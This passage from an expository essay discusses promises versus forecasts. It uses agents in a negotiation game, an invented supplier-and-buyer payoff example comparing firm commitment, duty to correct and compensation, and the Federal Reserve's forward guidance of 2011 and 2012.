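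The payment also leaves the speaker some freedom to change its plan. If events made an attack worth 10 to the speaker, it would attack, pay 4 and keep 6. The listener would get 4, the same as if the speaker had held. The binding agreements between Kramár's agents did not allow this, because they removed the forbidden moves. But they lasted only one turn, which limited the harm if a move turned out to be a mistake.

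Somebody has to write the contract, check what the speaker did and enforce payment. This is easy in a simulated game and much harder when the promise is vague or the agent has nothing of its own to lose. Fudenberg and colleagues add that it's unrealistic to commit in advance to a plan for circumstances that are hard to describe, which is one reason they favour a reputation for honesty.

### When the plan ought to change

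An invented example compares forcing a speaker to keep its plan with letting it change the plan. A supplier announces a delivery for Friday, and the buyer hires a crew to unload it. Usually the delivery goes ahead and each side gains 4. But one time in ten a bridge closes, and the supplier would lose 16 by delivering anyway. If it cancels, it gets 0, and the buyer loses 6 if the crew turns up for nothing but only 1 if the supplier gives a day's warning.

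| Rule | Supplier's average | Buyer's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier must always deliver | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| It may cancel without warning | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| It may cancel but must give warning | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| It may cancel if it makes up the buyer's whole loss | 3.1 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Forcing the supplier to deliver gives the lowest total payoff, because the supplier sometimes has to make a ruinous journey. A duty to correct the announcement avoids this and still protects most of what the buyer stood to lose. Compensation does as well overall as the duty to correct, because it gives the supplier its own reason to warn the buyer. To bring the buyer's payoff back up to 4, the supplier must pay 5 if it gives warning and 10 if it doesn't.

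Compensation is also easier to enforce than a duty to correct alone. The buyer can see when the warning came and whether the lorry arrived. To prove that the supplier delayed the warning, the buyer would have to know when the supplier changed its mind. With an AI agent, that would require a reliable record of its plans.

These rankings depend on the numbers. If the bridge almost never closed, a firm promise would cost the supplier little. If a warning could never reach the buyer in time, a duty to correct wouldn't help the buyer, and only a firm promise or compensation would. Correction is most useful when good reasons to change plans are fairly common and the listener can still adjust.

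### Forecasting one's own decisions

Central banks face this choice when they give *forward guidance*, telling the public where they expect to set interest rates. This guidance can be either a forecast or a promise. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low rates at least through mid-2013. If that was a forecast, it was sincere as long as the Federal Reserve expected such conditions, and raising rates early after an unexpected boom would not have broken a promise.

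In a deep slump, a central bank may promise to keep rates low even after the economy recovers, because expecting low rates encourages people to borrow and spend now. But once the recovery comes, the bank would rather raise rates to hold down inflation. The promise isn't self-committing, since its success removes the bank's reason to keep it. Economists call this kind of promise "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, and a mere forecast "Delphic", after the oracle at Delphi.

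Listeners who can't tell whether an announcement is a promise or a forecast may respond in opposite ways. When a central bank says "rates will stay low for two years," a business that takes this as a promise has a reason to invest. If it takes the statement as a forecast, it may conclude that the bank expects two bad years and delay investing.

A speaker can reduce the confusion by stating what would change its plan. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced its date with conditions. It expected to keep rates exceptionally low at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided forecast inflation was no higher than 2.5% and the public's long-term inflation expectations remained stable. A business could then follow the unemployment figures and revise its expectations without waiting for a correction. But this was still only what the Federal Reserve expected to do, and nothing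 bound it to do so once unemployment fell.
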